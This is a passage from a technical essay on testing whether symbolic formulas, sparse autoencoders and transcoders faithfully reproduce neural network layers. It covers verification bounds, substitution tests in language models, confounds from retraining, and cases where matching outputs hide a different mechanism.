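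Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran attacks of this sort on stand-ins for parts of language models. Their stand-ins are sparse networks rather than formulas. Only a few units are active at a time, and each active unit has a readable label. In their simplest test, they replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active units before and after. They measured overlap as the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For one stand-in for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the average overlap in the worst layer was only 0.27.

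That does not prove the stand-in wrong, since the synonym may also affect the language model. Ladner and Althoff report that GPT-2's prediction of the next word changed for 21% of these small edits. They also compared the stand-in with the model on the altered input, which is necessary to separate the two effects.

### Covering a whole region

Checks on a finite grid can provide a proof if the gap cannot change too quickly between grid points. If the slope of the gap never exceeds L, moving a distance r from a checked point can raise the gap by at most L·r.

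The slope of the gap between the line and the sigmoid is never more than 0.25. We can divide the range from −2 to 2 into 40 cells of width 0.1 and check the gap at each midpoint. The largest is 0.112. Every input in the range is within 0.05 of a midpoint, so the gap is at most 0.112 + 0.25 × 0.05, which is less than 0.125, everywhere in the range. This bound needs no confidence level, and it took fewer evaluations than the 42 random draws that would probably have caught a single failure.

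The bound on the slope rules out hidden spikes. The spike at x = 1 has a slope of up to 858, so the same 40 checks would prove nothing useful about a formula containing it. Formulas with reciprocals may have no bound on their slope.

Grids also become impractical as the number of inputs rises. With ten cells along each axis, a grid over three inputs has 1,000 cells. Tan and colleagues used 32 input variables when they fitted formulas to the layers of a language model, and a grid over 32 inputs has 10³² cells. A computer that checked a billion cells a second would need about 3 million billion years to cover it.

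If the number of possible inputs is finite, it may be feasible to try them all. For a counting task, SymTorch's notebook draws 25 random strings of four digits, each 0 or 1. Only 16 such strings exist, so testing the model on all of them would have taken fewer runs than testing it on the sample.

### Checking equivalence by calculation

Verification programs cover a region without testing every point. One basic technique is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. When x is between 1.9 and 2, the sigmoid is between 0.870 and 0.881 and the line is between 0.975 and 1, so the gap must be between 0.094 and 0.130. The true range is narrower, from 0.105 to 0.119, because the calculation doesn't account for both functions rising together. Splitting the range of x into smaller pieces brings the bounds closer to the true range but takes more computation.

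Another approach suits networks of ReLUs. Each unit is either off and outputs 0, or on and passes its input through unchanged. As long as no unit switches between on and off, the network is a linear function, and the largest difference between two linear functions in a region with flat sides is easy to find. The program goes through the possible combinations of on and off units. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) extends a method of this type from one network to several. The extended method can prove that two networks stay within a tolerance ε of each other, or find an input where they do not.

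The number of combinations can double with every added unit. Teuber and colleagues also proved that the problem is coNP-complete, so a counterexample is quick to check once found, but no known method proves equivalence quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A formula with sines or exponentials is not made of linear pieces, so it needs range calculations or a similar technique as well.

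Ladner and Althoff combine verification with attacks. They call a stand-in δ-equivalent to part of a model on a region if no output differs by more than δ anywhere in that region. (Here δ is the size of the gap, whereas in (ε, δ)-functional equivalence it is the share of exceptions.) An attack gives a lower bound on the worst gap, and the verifier gives an upper bound.

For each test sentence, the region was meant to contain the inputs a layer receives when synonyms replace the sentence's words. The verifier could not track these changes through the whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff built each layer's region from activations recorded from altered sentences. For one surrogate in layer 1 of GPT-2, they proved that the gap between surrogate and model typically stays below 1. This bound is not especially tight, because the altered sentences changed the model's own values by similar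 amounts.

Results were worse for later layers, where both bounds rose, so a weak verifier cannot be the only cause. Ladner and Althoff retrained the stand-in for layer 6 with the verified bound in its training objective, which cut the bound by about 90%. Even so, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 most active units that the unit would stay in the top 20 under every change in the region.

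*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies range calculations to a different part of language models. It starts from an observation about attention on one input and certifies that the observation holds for a bounded set of small changes to that input. Each proof covers only inputs near the original, so each input of interest needs a separate calculation.

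### Proofs that use an explanation

Verifiers usually work from the network's weights, with no explanation of what the network is doing. A person who has that explanation can sometimes write a proof that needs much less computation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers trained to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 of these transformers from different random starting points and compared 102 ways of proving a minimum accuracy.

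| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 |

There are about 16.8 million possible sequences, and trying them all gives the exact accuracy. The cubic proof relies on these transformers having only three separate paths from input to output. It shows that if a transformer is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on related sequences with four. The proof needs about 4 million times fewer operations than trying every sequence, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points below the exact figure.

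The sub-cubic proof also uses an explanation of how the transformers work: they give more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that receives the most. Gross and colleagues assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out, so a poor explanation gives a weak bound but never a false one. Among proofs of the same length, bounds tended to be tighter for transformers that fitted the explanation better.

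An error bound grows quickly when a proof assumes the worst case at every step. One matrix in these transformers is the product of several smaller ones, and a simple approximation of the product has only a small error. When Gross and colleagues approximated each factor separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound came out orders of magnitude too large, which made the proof worthless. They consider this the main obstacle to proofs of this kind. Proofs about chains of surrogates would face the same problem, since each formula passes its error on to the next.

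Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, come closest to a proof about a formula that replaces a hidden layer. Their network adds two whole numbers a and b modulo 59, which means that it returns the remainder of a + b after division by 59. Its hidden layer has 512 ReLUs. They found that, apart from a scaling factor, groups of these units approximate the integral

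∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c))

with φ running from −π to π. Here c is a possible answer and k is one of four frequencies that the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each unit supplies one thin rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate the area under the curve.

The proof works like the grid argument. The relevant curve has a slope of at most 2, so it cannot stray far from the height of a narrow rectangle. Adding up the possible errors gives a bound for all inputs at once, in a time that grows only in proportion to the number of units. Yip and colleagues also measured the true error by trying every input. Both figures are relative to the average size of the integral:

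| Frequency | True error | Error bound proved |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The bounds are 11 to 16 times larger than the true errors. They are still below 1, the error of a formula that always returns 0, so the integral explains something about the layer. Yip and colleagues attribute this gap to their own incomplete understanding, because errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel and the team does not know how to calculate that effect without a lot of computation.

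Another 150 networks were trained to see whether the result was a fluke. In 100 of the 151 networks, including the original, every unit had the expected match between its input and output frequencies. These 100 networks gave 358 combinations of network and frequency, and in 82% of them the measured errors were all below 0.1. The median bound for those combinations was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a naive bound.

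With only 3,481 pairs of inputs, trying them all is easy and gives a far better answer than the compact proof. The compact proof is useful for testing the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this purpose because the tightness of the bound reflects how accurate the explanation is, and the length of the proof reflects how simple the explanation is.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) notes that researchers have so far written these proofs by hand, and identifies this as the main bottleneck in applying the method to large models.

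## Putting the formula in the layer's place

The substitution test runs the network with the formula in the layer's place and compares the final output with the normal one. This directly measures how the formula's error affects the rest of the network. The size of the error does not determine that effect, as the sigmoid example showed.

### Running the test

The test has four steps:

1. Run the unchanged network on inputs that played no part in fitting the formula, and record its final outputs.
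2. Replace the layer with the formula, leave all the other weights alone, and run the same inputs again.
3. Remove the layer, or fix it at its average output, and run them a third time.
4. Measure how far the formula moves the outputs from their normal values, and compare that with the effect of removing the layer.

The formula receives the network's own activations, as in an isolated comparison, but every later layer has to work with the formula's output.

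In the two-unit network from the chained comparison, for example, the first unit computes h = s(x) and the second computes s(8h − 6). Here the line 0.5 + 0.25x replaces only the first unit, and removing that unit means setting h to 0.

| x | Normal output | With the line | First unit removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.500 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.740 | 0.881 | 0.002 |
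| 4 | 0.865 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

The line does much better than removal at all four inputs. Its error is more than four times larger at x = 4 than at x = 2 (0.518 against 0.119), but the final output changes slightly less, by 0.133 instead of 0.141. At x = 4 the second unit is already close to its maximum, so the line cannot raise it much further.

A language model's final output is a probability for every possible next token. The usual summary is either the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, or the perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. Lower is better for both. A model that always spread its probability evenly over ten tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 10.

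Much of the experience with substitution tests comes from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of features, ideally readable ones. *SharedSAE* (2026) scores such a replacement by the share of the loss that it recovers:

share recovered = (loss with layer removed − loss with replacement) / (loss with layer removed − normal loss)

Here "removed" means that the layer's average output takes the place of its activations. The score is 1 if putting the formula in the layer's place leaves the loss unchanged and 0 if the formula does no better than that average.

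A replacement can recover a high share of the loss added by removing a layer and still seriously damage the model. If removing the layer raises the loss from 2 to 12, a replacement with a loss of 3 recovers 90% of the increase, but perplexity still rises from 7.4 to 20. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction errors can harm a model about as much as cutting its training compute to 10%.

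The loss also depends only on the probability of the correct token. Suppose the original model gives 0.5 to the correct token and 0.4 and 0.1 to two others, and the replacement swaps the 0.4 and the 0.1. The loss is the same, but the model's second choice has changed. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p·log(p/q), compares all the original probabilities p with the new ones q. It is 0 only if they are identical, and in this example it is 0.42. *SharedSAE* reports both the share recovered and the KL divergence, which is the better measure for a claim about fidelity.

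### The direction of an error

Let e be the formula's error on one input, with one number for each unit. If the error is small, the network's output changes by approximately

Δy ≈ J e

where J, the Jacobian, is a table of sensitivities. Each entry gives the rate at which one output changes as one activation changes.

Suppose a layer has two units and the network has two outputs. The first output changes by 10 for each unit of change in the first activation, the second output changes by 0.1 for each unit of change in the second activation, and there are no other effects. Two formulas with errors of the same size can then do very different amounts of damage:

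| Error in the layer | Size of the error | Change in the outputs | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.01, 0.5) | 0.50 | (0.1, 0.05) | 0.11 |
| (0.5, 0.01) | 0.50 | (5.0, 0.001) | 5.0 |

Size here means the square root of the sum of the squares. Both formulas have a mean squared error of 0.125, so measuring that error more precisely would not distinguish them. The second formula changes the output about 45 times as much as the first.

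The average of eᵀJᵀJe is a score that accounts for sensitivity. It approximates the squared change in the output, and is 0.0125 for the first error and 25 for the second. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) averages the matrix JᵀJ over 8,000 events and uses its eigenvectors to rank directions in a layer by their effect on the output. *Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (2026) derives a similar result for image generators that predict a compressed description of an image and then decode it into pixels. Two generators with equally accurate descriptions can produce different pixel errors because the decoder is more sensitive in some directions than in others.

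The approximation holds only for small errors. In the two-unit network, it predicts a change of 0.038 at x = 1, which is correct to three decimals. At x = 4 it predicts 0.48, but the true change is 0.13. Measuring the effect of a large error therefore requires actually substituting the formula for the layer.

In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that putting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction into GPT-2 changed the predictions much more than moving the activations the same distance in a random direction, suggesting that the autoencoder's errors point in especially harmful directions. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) confirmed the gap on about 2 million tokens but found that much of it came from the type of random noise used for comparison. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, and noise that spreads equally in all directions has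 relatively little effect on GPT-2. With noise that had the same covariances as real activations, the gap mostly closed, although it still varied from layer to layer.

So the autoencoder's errors were not as unusual as they first seemed. Errors of realistic shape do more harm than the same amount of evenly spread noise, and a formula's errors probably do too, so adding evenly spread noise to a layer would be a poor way to estimate how much error the network can tolerate. Conversely, Lee and Heimersheim note that autoencoders trained to preserve the model's output generally have large reconstruction errors but a low KL divergence.

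These errors also don't average out as independent noise would. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that bigger autoencoders also do badly on most of the tokens that a small one does badly on. A formula likewise makes the same error every time it is given the same input.

The layer's position also matters. For one model, *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) reports a KL divergence of 12.05 bits when the reconstruction replaced the activations at layer 4, and 1.11 bits at layer 30. The model's most likely token stayed the same in 0.8% of cases at layer 4 and 67% at layer 30. An early reconstruction may be less accurate, or the many later layers may amplify a small error. Reporting the reconstruction error at the layer alongside the change in output helps to distinguish these two explanations.

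R² does not reliably predict the damage either. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, replaced single blocks of small language models with the best linear fit. In the eleventh block of Pythia-160m, the fit had an R² of 0.86 and raised perplexity by 12. In the eleventh block of GPT-2, the fit had an R² of only 0.67 but raised perplexity by 5.5. The comparison is rough because these are different models with different starting perplexities. Whipp also found that one output in an early GPT-2 block had about 100 times the median variance, so a pooled R² could be high even if the fit failed on many other outputs.

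### Formulas inside Qwen2.5-1.5B

Tan and colleagues ran what is probably the largest substitution test of symbolic formulas so far, on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 28 layers. Each layer contains an MLP block, a small network that processes one token's activations at a time and adds its result to a running total. The block takes in 1,536 numbers, expands them to 8,960 and returns 1,536.

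That is far too many variables for a formula search, so they reduced the block's inputs to 32 principal components and its outputs to eight. They then fitted eight formulas per block, one for each output component, to 6,000 samples drawn from the training text. They compared four conditions:

- the unchanged model, with a perplexity of 10.79 on the test text
- deletion, with the MLP block skipped
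- compression, with the real block still running but its inputs and outputs reduced to 32 and eight components
- formulas, with the same compression and the formulas in place of the block

To decide which blocks to replace, they tried the formulas in each of the 28 layers separately and ranked the layers by how much perplexity rose on the validation text. They then replaced blocks in that order, starting with the smallest rise. The table shows the rise in test perplexity.

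| Blocks replaced | Formulas | Compression only | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 0.565 |
| 4 | 2.547 | 2.955 | 3.815 |
| 7 | 6.375 | 10.059 | 9.262 |
| 10 | 19.723 | 58.727 | 40.816 |

With one block replaced, the formulas avoid (0.565 − 0.444)/0.565, or about 21%, of the damage from deletion. With seven, they avoid 31%. The damage grows faster than the number of blocks. Replacing the seven blocks one at a time does 3.2 points of damage in total on the validation text, but replacing them together does 6.4 points on the test text. *No Free Swap* (2026) found the same pattern when deleting whole layers from GPT-2 Medium, where three deletions did 5.1%, 5.4% and 6.5% damage separately, but 22.3% together.

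Because the surrogate consistently does better than deletion, Tan and colleagues conclude that it "genuinely captures MLP behavior". The results support a weaker claim, that the formulas are better than deletion in the layers where replacement does least harm. Replacing one block with its formula still causes 79% of the damage that deleting the block does.

Even the 21% may not come from anything the formulas compute. The compression step subtracts the average activations before fitting and adds them back afterwards, so a surrogate that ignored its input would still return the block's average output, which deletion loses. A constant baseline would show how much of the advantage comes from that average, and a linear map from the same 32 components to the same eight would show whether the formulas add anything beyond a linear fit. Linear maps can replace some blocks with little damage. Balogh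 (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, replaced single MLP blocks of GPT-2 Medium with full-size linear maps, and the least harmful replacement raised perplexity by 1.6%. The single-block formulas in Qwen raised it by 4.1%, though in a different model and with much stronger compression.

The deletion baseline may also be flawed. Tan and colleagues describe it as replacing the MLP with an identity function, which returns its input unchanged. But the model adds the MLP's output to a running total, so deleting the MLP means returning zero. If the code did return the input, it added an extra copy of that input to the total, which might make the baseline worse than a true deletion. The formulas' advantage would then be partly an artefact.

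### The failure in layer 1

The ranking also produced one severe failure, in layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0). The model's normal perplexity on the validation text is 10.6. Compression alone raised it by 4.8 points, and the formulas raised it by 1,982, which left the model almost unable to predict the text.

The result for layer 1 is unusual. In 24 of the 28 layers, the degradation from the formulas was within 0.07 points of the degradation from compression alone. A plausible explanation is that the formulas for layer 1 give huge values on some inputs that the 6,000 samples didn't include. The search could use reciprocals and exponentials, and the reciprocals in the language-model addition formula produced spikes of this kind. Another possibility is that the block occasionally produces very large activations that the model depends on and the formulas don't reproduce. Comparing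 the formulas with the compressed block token by token would show which explanation is right.

The greedy selection did not choose layer 1 for replacement in the final models, which is sensible when the goal is a faster model. But the failure at layer 1 should count as evidence for any claim about how replaceable MLP blocks are in general. The ten replaced blocks all come from the middle of the network, layers 9 to 18.

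### Better scores without a closer match

With seven blocks replaced, the compressed real blocks give worse perplexity than deletion (10.059 against 9.262), and the formulas give much better perplexity than both (6.375). This is odd if perplexity measures how well a replacement matches the layer, because the compressed blocks use the layer's own trained weights.

The formulas have the same 32 input components and eight output components as the compressed blocks. A perfect copy of the compressed blocks would therefore have raised perplexity by 10.059. The formulas raised it by less, so they compute something different. They may be closer to the original blocks than the compressed blocks are, but perplexity cannot establish that.

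One possible reason for the advantage is that a formula fitted by least squares returns something near the average for any part of the output about which the 32 components carry little information. A compressed real block has no such tendency, and because its inputs are distorted and unlike those in its training, it may return a large, wrong value. Over several blocks in a row, predictions near the average could therefore be much less harmful, even if they reproduce little of what each block does.

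*ScopeSAE* (2026) reports a clearer case of a good score with a poor match. When the reconstruction from its sparse autoencoder replaced the real activations, the model predicted the next token better. But the model's output moved further from the original than it did with TopK, a standard type of sparse autoencoder (a KL divergence of 495 against 109), and the reconstruction error was also higher (0.24 against 0.13). *ScopeSAE* argues that this is not a defect, because the reconstruction drops parts of the activations that do not help prediction. That may be a good reason to use the autoencoder in a predictor, but the original model does have those parts, so dropping them makes the reconstruction less faithful.

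A formula that matched the layer perfectly would leave the loss unchanged, so a lower loss doesn't indicate a closer match. If the formula is faithful, both the KL divergence from the network's original output and the formula's error against the layer itself should be small.

### Retraining the rest of the network

Some researchers retrain the remaining layers after inserting the formula. This often restores much of the lost performance and makes sense if they want a fast or readable network. But the network's performance then no longer tests how faithfully the formula reproduces the original layer, because the remaining layers can learn to compensate for the formula's errors.

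The formula 1 − s(x) is an absurd surrogate for the sigmoid unit because it falls whenever the unit rises. For inputs spread evenly around 0, its R² is −3. If it replaces the first unit in the two-unit network, retraining could change the second unit from s(8h − 6) to s(2 − 8h), which would make the final output exactly right for every input. A badly wrong formula can therefore pass the test after retraining, because the test checks only whether the replacement kept the information that later layers need.

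Soybelman, Schiavi and colleagues (2024) give a real example in *Accelerating Graph-based Tracking Tasks with Symbolic Regression*. Their network takes hits, the points where particles cross a simulated detector, and separates those on the track of interest from the background. They replaced its three blocks with formulas one at a time, retraining the remaining blocks after each of the first two replacements.

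| Blocks replaced | Signal hits kept | Background hits removed | Signal share of hits in the final track |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 96.3% | 93.9% | 96.8% |
| first | 94.8% | 93.5% | 95.9% |
| first and second | 92.7% | 93.0% | 94.9% |
| all three | 85.5% | 71.1% | 83.3% |

The large drop comes with the last block, when nothing remains to retrain. Soybelman and colleagues report similar drops for the earlier blocks when they skipped the retraining, so the small losses in the middle rows are due in large part to the rest of the network adapting, and the large drop doesn't necessarily mean that the last block is harder to fit. The researchers also chose new settings for the step that groups the hits in each version, so every version, including the last, could adjust somewhat.

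The goal was a tracker that could run quickly on specialised hardware, and the retrained version with two formulas suits that goal well. Checking whether the formulas describe the original blocks would require the results without retraining.

A network with replaced layers can outperform the original after retraining, but the retraining itself may be the cause, so the result doesn't show that the original layers were harmful. Balogh replaced four MLP blocks of GPT-2 Medium with linear maps, fine-tuned the model, and got a perplexity 10.2% below the original's. Fine-tuning without any replacement lowered perplexity by 14.8%, so training can account for the whole improvement. A version that added a trained switch between the linear maps and the nonlinear blocks lowered it by 17.3%, so only 2.5 percentage points can be attributed to the new design.

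Whipp controls for this by fine-tuning only the replacement for 200 steps and giving the original block the same amount of extra training. This allows a fair comparison of their predictive performance, but the fine-tuned replacement is no longer the one fitted to the original block. He therefore also measures the effect of each replacement before any fine-tuning, which is the measurement relevant to fidelity.

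### The Lorenz hybrid

The Lorenz experiment by Tan and colleagues has both problems because the network with formulas predicts better than the original, and they also retrained one version. The network takes ten observed numbers and predicts how fast each is changing. A linear encoder reduces the ten numbers to three, an MLP computes how fast those three are changing, and a linear decoder converts the result into the ten predicted rates. Tan and colleagues replaced only the MLP, using three formulas built from addition, subtraction and multiplication. In the retrained version, they kept the formulas fixed and adjusted the encoder and decoder.

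They trained the network on the first half of one simulated path. On the second half, the mean squared errors against the true rates of change were:

| Version | Error |
|---|---|
| Original network | 8.18 |
| With formulas | 15.65 |
| With formulas, retrained | 12.66 |

The variance of the true rates is about 8,631, so all three versions have an R² above 0.998, even though the formulas nearly double the network's error. On the 200 new paths mentioned earlier, the formulas have a lower error than the network, including in the retrained version.

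These errors measure how far the network and the formulas each are from the truth, which limits how far they can be from each other but does not determine it. On the second half of the original path, the typical errors (the square roots) are 2.86 for the network and 3.96 for the formulas, so the typical gap between their predictions must be between 1.10 (the difference) and 6.82 (the sum).

The lower error on the new paths is evidence about the Lorenz system, not about fidelity. The system's true equations contain only sums and products of variables, so formulas made from the same operations are more likely to remain accurate on new paths than a network that has learned one path in detail. Even this evidence is not conclusive, because two of the three extracted formulas contain products of three variables. The true equations never multiply more than two, and this would also hold in the encoder's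 coordinates if the encoder had found an exact linear transformation. The extra terms could reflect errors in the network or accidents of the search.

To test fidelity on the 200 new paths, one would compare the formulas' predictions with the network's predictions and ignore the true rates.

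## Why matching outputs does not show a matching mechanism

A formula that passes every check so far stays close to the layer's output on fresh inputs of the right kind, and hardly changes the network's output when it replaces the layer. These checks compare only results. Different calculations can give the same results, so the checks can't show that the formula and the layer work in the same way.

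### Two ways to find the larger number

A network of ReLUs can find the larger of two numbers, a and b, in at least two ways. It can compute a + ReLU(b − a), which starts from a and adds any amount by which b exceeds it. It can also compute b + ReLU(a − b), which starts from b.

| a | b | Hidden value when starting from a | Hidden value when starting from b | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
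| 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The two expressions give the same output for every possible input pair, so even testing every pair would not distinguish them. A preference for short formulas doesn't help either, because the expressions are equally long.

The two networks behave differently if something changes inside them. If a fault holds the hidden value at 0, the network that starts from a always returns a, and the other always returns b. For the inputs 3 and 5, only one of them would still be right. Anyone who wants to repair or edit the network needs to know which calculation it performs.

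### Inside a layer and between layers

Comparing hidden values would distinguish these two networks, since for the inputs 3 and 5 one has a hidden value of 2 and the other has 0. Matching a network layer by layer is therefore a stricter check than comparing final outputs. If each formula matches its layer when given the network's own activations, the formulas describe the same intermediate results as the network, in the same order.

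Such a match does not show how each layer computes its output. This hardly matters for a single layer of units, because anyone can read each unit's calculation from its weights. It matters more when the "layer" is a block with internal steps. The MLP blocks that Tan and colleagues replaced in Qwen2.5-1.5B each compute 8,960 intermediate values, and a formula could match a block's output perfectly without having a counterpart to any of them.

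A match also does not show which of its inputs the layer uses. In the earlier example where h₁ and h₂ always add up to 1, the surrogate s(8h₁ − 4) equals the unit s(4h₁ − 4h₂) for every input to the network. But the surrogate uses only h₁, while the unit depends equally on h₁ and h₂. SRNet's formula for the "adult" network is an extreme case, because almost any other unit could have taken the place of unit 85 in it.

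### A replacement that memorises

The clearest demonstration that a good match can come from a wrong mechanism involves transcoders. A transcoder replaces a layer or block of a network. It reads the layer's input and predicts its output using a large set of features, and a penalty during training keeps all but a few of them at zero on any one input. Because a transcoder replaces the layer's computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder only redescribes its activations, a transcoder can reach the right output by the wrong steps.

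Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a case where he knew the original mechanism exactly. The layer takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, which two ReLUs per number can do:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Each number in a training input had a fixed probability of being a random value between −1 and 1, and was otherwise 0. The transcoder trained on these inputs learned almost exactly the original ReLUs.

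Olah then made one particular input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly in the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature, which he calls a datapoint feature. It adds this to the output:

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

Here p·x is the sum of the first three inputs, and λ and b are constants set by training. For example, with λ = 1 and b = 2, the feature equals 1 at p and contributes (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), the correct answer. When p made up 5% of the data, the datapoint feature appeared, and the ordinary features for the first three numbers shifted so that they stayed off at p.

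The sparsity penalty explains why, since the original mechanism needs three active units to handle p and the datapoint feature needs only one. The more often p appears, the more this difference reduces the total penalty. Olah says datapoint features need both repetition and a sparsity penalty to form. When he varied the two, their product determined whether the features formed.

The original layer processes p the same way as any other input, so the transcoder misrepresents how the layer works. Its outputs are also wrong for inputs near p. If the first number in p drops from 1 to 0.9, the layer's first three outputs become (0.9, 1, 1). With the constants above and no other feature active, the transcoder would return (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). A random sample from the training data would include p many times but almost never a point so close to it.

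Something similar can happen in symbolic regression, because a preference for short formulas can favor a term that fits one influential data point. The reciprocal that spiked near 69 in the formulas for a language model's addition looks like an example, although that point was probably influential because one answer was very wrong, not because the point was repeated.

As a possible remedy, Olah proposes matching the layer's table of sensitivities, the Jacobian. At p, the layer's first output depends only on its first input. The datapoint feature makes each of the first three outputs depend on all three inputs. Training can therefore penalise the difference:

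‖J_layer − J_transcoder‖² (the sum of the squared differences between entries)

Computing the full tables would take a lot of computation for a large model. Instead, the program can pick a random direction, compare how the outputs of the layer and the transcoder change after a small step in that direction, and average over many directions. This gives the same penalty up to a constant factor. In the toy model, the penalty removed the datapoint feature, but the features for the first three numbers were still slightly wrong.

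Olah has two reservations about the method. A transcoder can get a misleadingly good match by learning barely active features with large weights, which change its sensitivities but contribute little to its output. A perfect match may also be undesirable in a real model, where one feature is often spread over several units that also serve other features. The Jacobian then contains many small entries that a clean description should leave out. He asks readers to treat the whole note with low confidence, like preliminary results at a lab meeting. The example proves that a transcoder can memorise something the original layer did not, but it does not show how often this happens in real models.

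### Skipping a step

Olah notes that a single-layer transcoder's mechanism can differ only so much from the network's, because the transcoder has to reproduce the network's true values after every layer. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to have the same memory contents after every operation would probably be the same program.

Features in a cross-layer transcoder read from one layer but can write to the outputs of that layer and every later one. This design is meant to let a feature that several layers build up together appear only once in the description. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that it also allows the transcoder to skip steps in the network's computation.

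The researchers set the weights of a small network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four units:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1). If a and c are true and b and d are false, then e and g are 1, f and h are 0, and i is 1. If only one of the XORs is true, the four values add up to 1 and i is 0.

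A cross-layer transcoder with 32 possible features per layer, trained on all 16 inputs, reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, with about two features active in the first layer and none in the second. Only eight features were ever active. Four each responded to one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and the other four each detected that one of the XORs was false. Together they formed a lookup table from the inputs directly to i.

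In the real network, i depends on the inputs only through e, f, g and h, and cutting the connection between the two layers breaks the computation. Ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, also matched perfectly, and the second-layer transcoder read only those four values. So matching the values at every layer is not enough to establish the order of steps. Each layer's replacement must also take its input from the previous layer, as it does when formulas are compared in isolation or chained together.

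The sparsity penalty is again the cause. It grows with the number of active features, but once a feature is active, writing to more layers increases the penalty little or not at all. Some versions of the penalty also depend on the size of what a feature writes, measured over all layers at once. A feature that writes with strength 1 to each of four layers then adds √4 = 2 to the penalty, while four separate features, each writing to one layer, would add 4.

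The evidence from real language models is weaker. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while similarly trained per-layer transcoders had about the same number in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the contribution to the predicted token came from features in the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder. With per-layer transcoders, the total contribution grew steadily from layer to layer.

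The researchers also looked at how Gemma continues the text of the MIT licence, a standard software licence, where the next word is "sell". The per-layer transcoders included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active in 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and in none of 20 others, and suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead. The cross-layer transcoder seemed to have no such features, so anyone reading it would conclude that the model had memorised the licence. Nobody knows the true mechanism, and the researchers accept that the per-layer transcoders could be showing structure that the model doesn't have. The two sets of transcoders also came from different groups, so other differences in training could account for part of the contrast.

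### Is agreement on unfamiliar inputs enough?

In online discussion of this work, one critic asked for inputs on which the cross-layer transcoder and the network give different outputs. Such inputs should be easy to find by using values other than 1 and −1. In this critic's view, faithfulness is about behavior on unfamiliar inputs, and a wrong circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on those inputs.

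One of the researchers agreed that the test would be interesting but did not think it would settle the question. Two programs can multiply any numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs match on every input, familiar or not, even though they work differently. The critic declined to argue over definitions and repeated that only the wrong predictions were interesting.

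Another critic asked whether the skipped step matters, since a single layer could compute the whole expression exactly. The reply was that a transcoder is supposed to teach people how the original model solved the task, not achieve perfect reconstruction.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because much depends on what counts as an unfamiliar input. The two ways of finding the larger number give the same answer for all a and b, but different answers once something other than a and b sets the hidden value. Someone who will only ever run the network can ignore this difference. But for someone who plans to edit the network, or wants to know what happens when part of it fails, a wrong mechanism leads to wrong predictions, even if the function is right for every input.

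### Wetzel's objection and his alternative

In *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, Wetzel (2024) argues that replicating a network's output with a symbolic surrogate is different from interpreting the network, because nothing guarantees that the surrogate uses the same features.

His demonstration uses data with four variables and two classes. In one class, x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ are both greater than 1, and in the other both are less than 1, so either product is enough to classify every case. He trained a network on these data and separately ran a symbolic search for a formula that classified them. The search returned x₁x₂. The network relied on x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and its output correlated only weakly with either product alone.

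The formula and the network would classify a case differently if one product were above 1 and the other below, but the data contain no such case. Suppose x₁x₂ is 1.2, x₃x₄ is 0.3, and the network separates the classes where the two products sum to 2. The formula puts this case in the first class, while the network puts it in the second.

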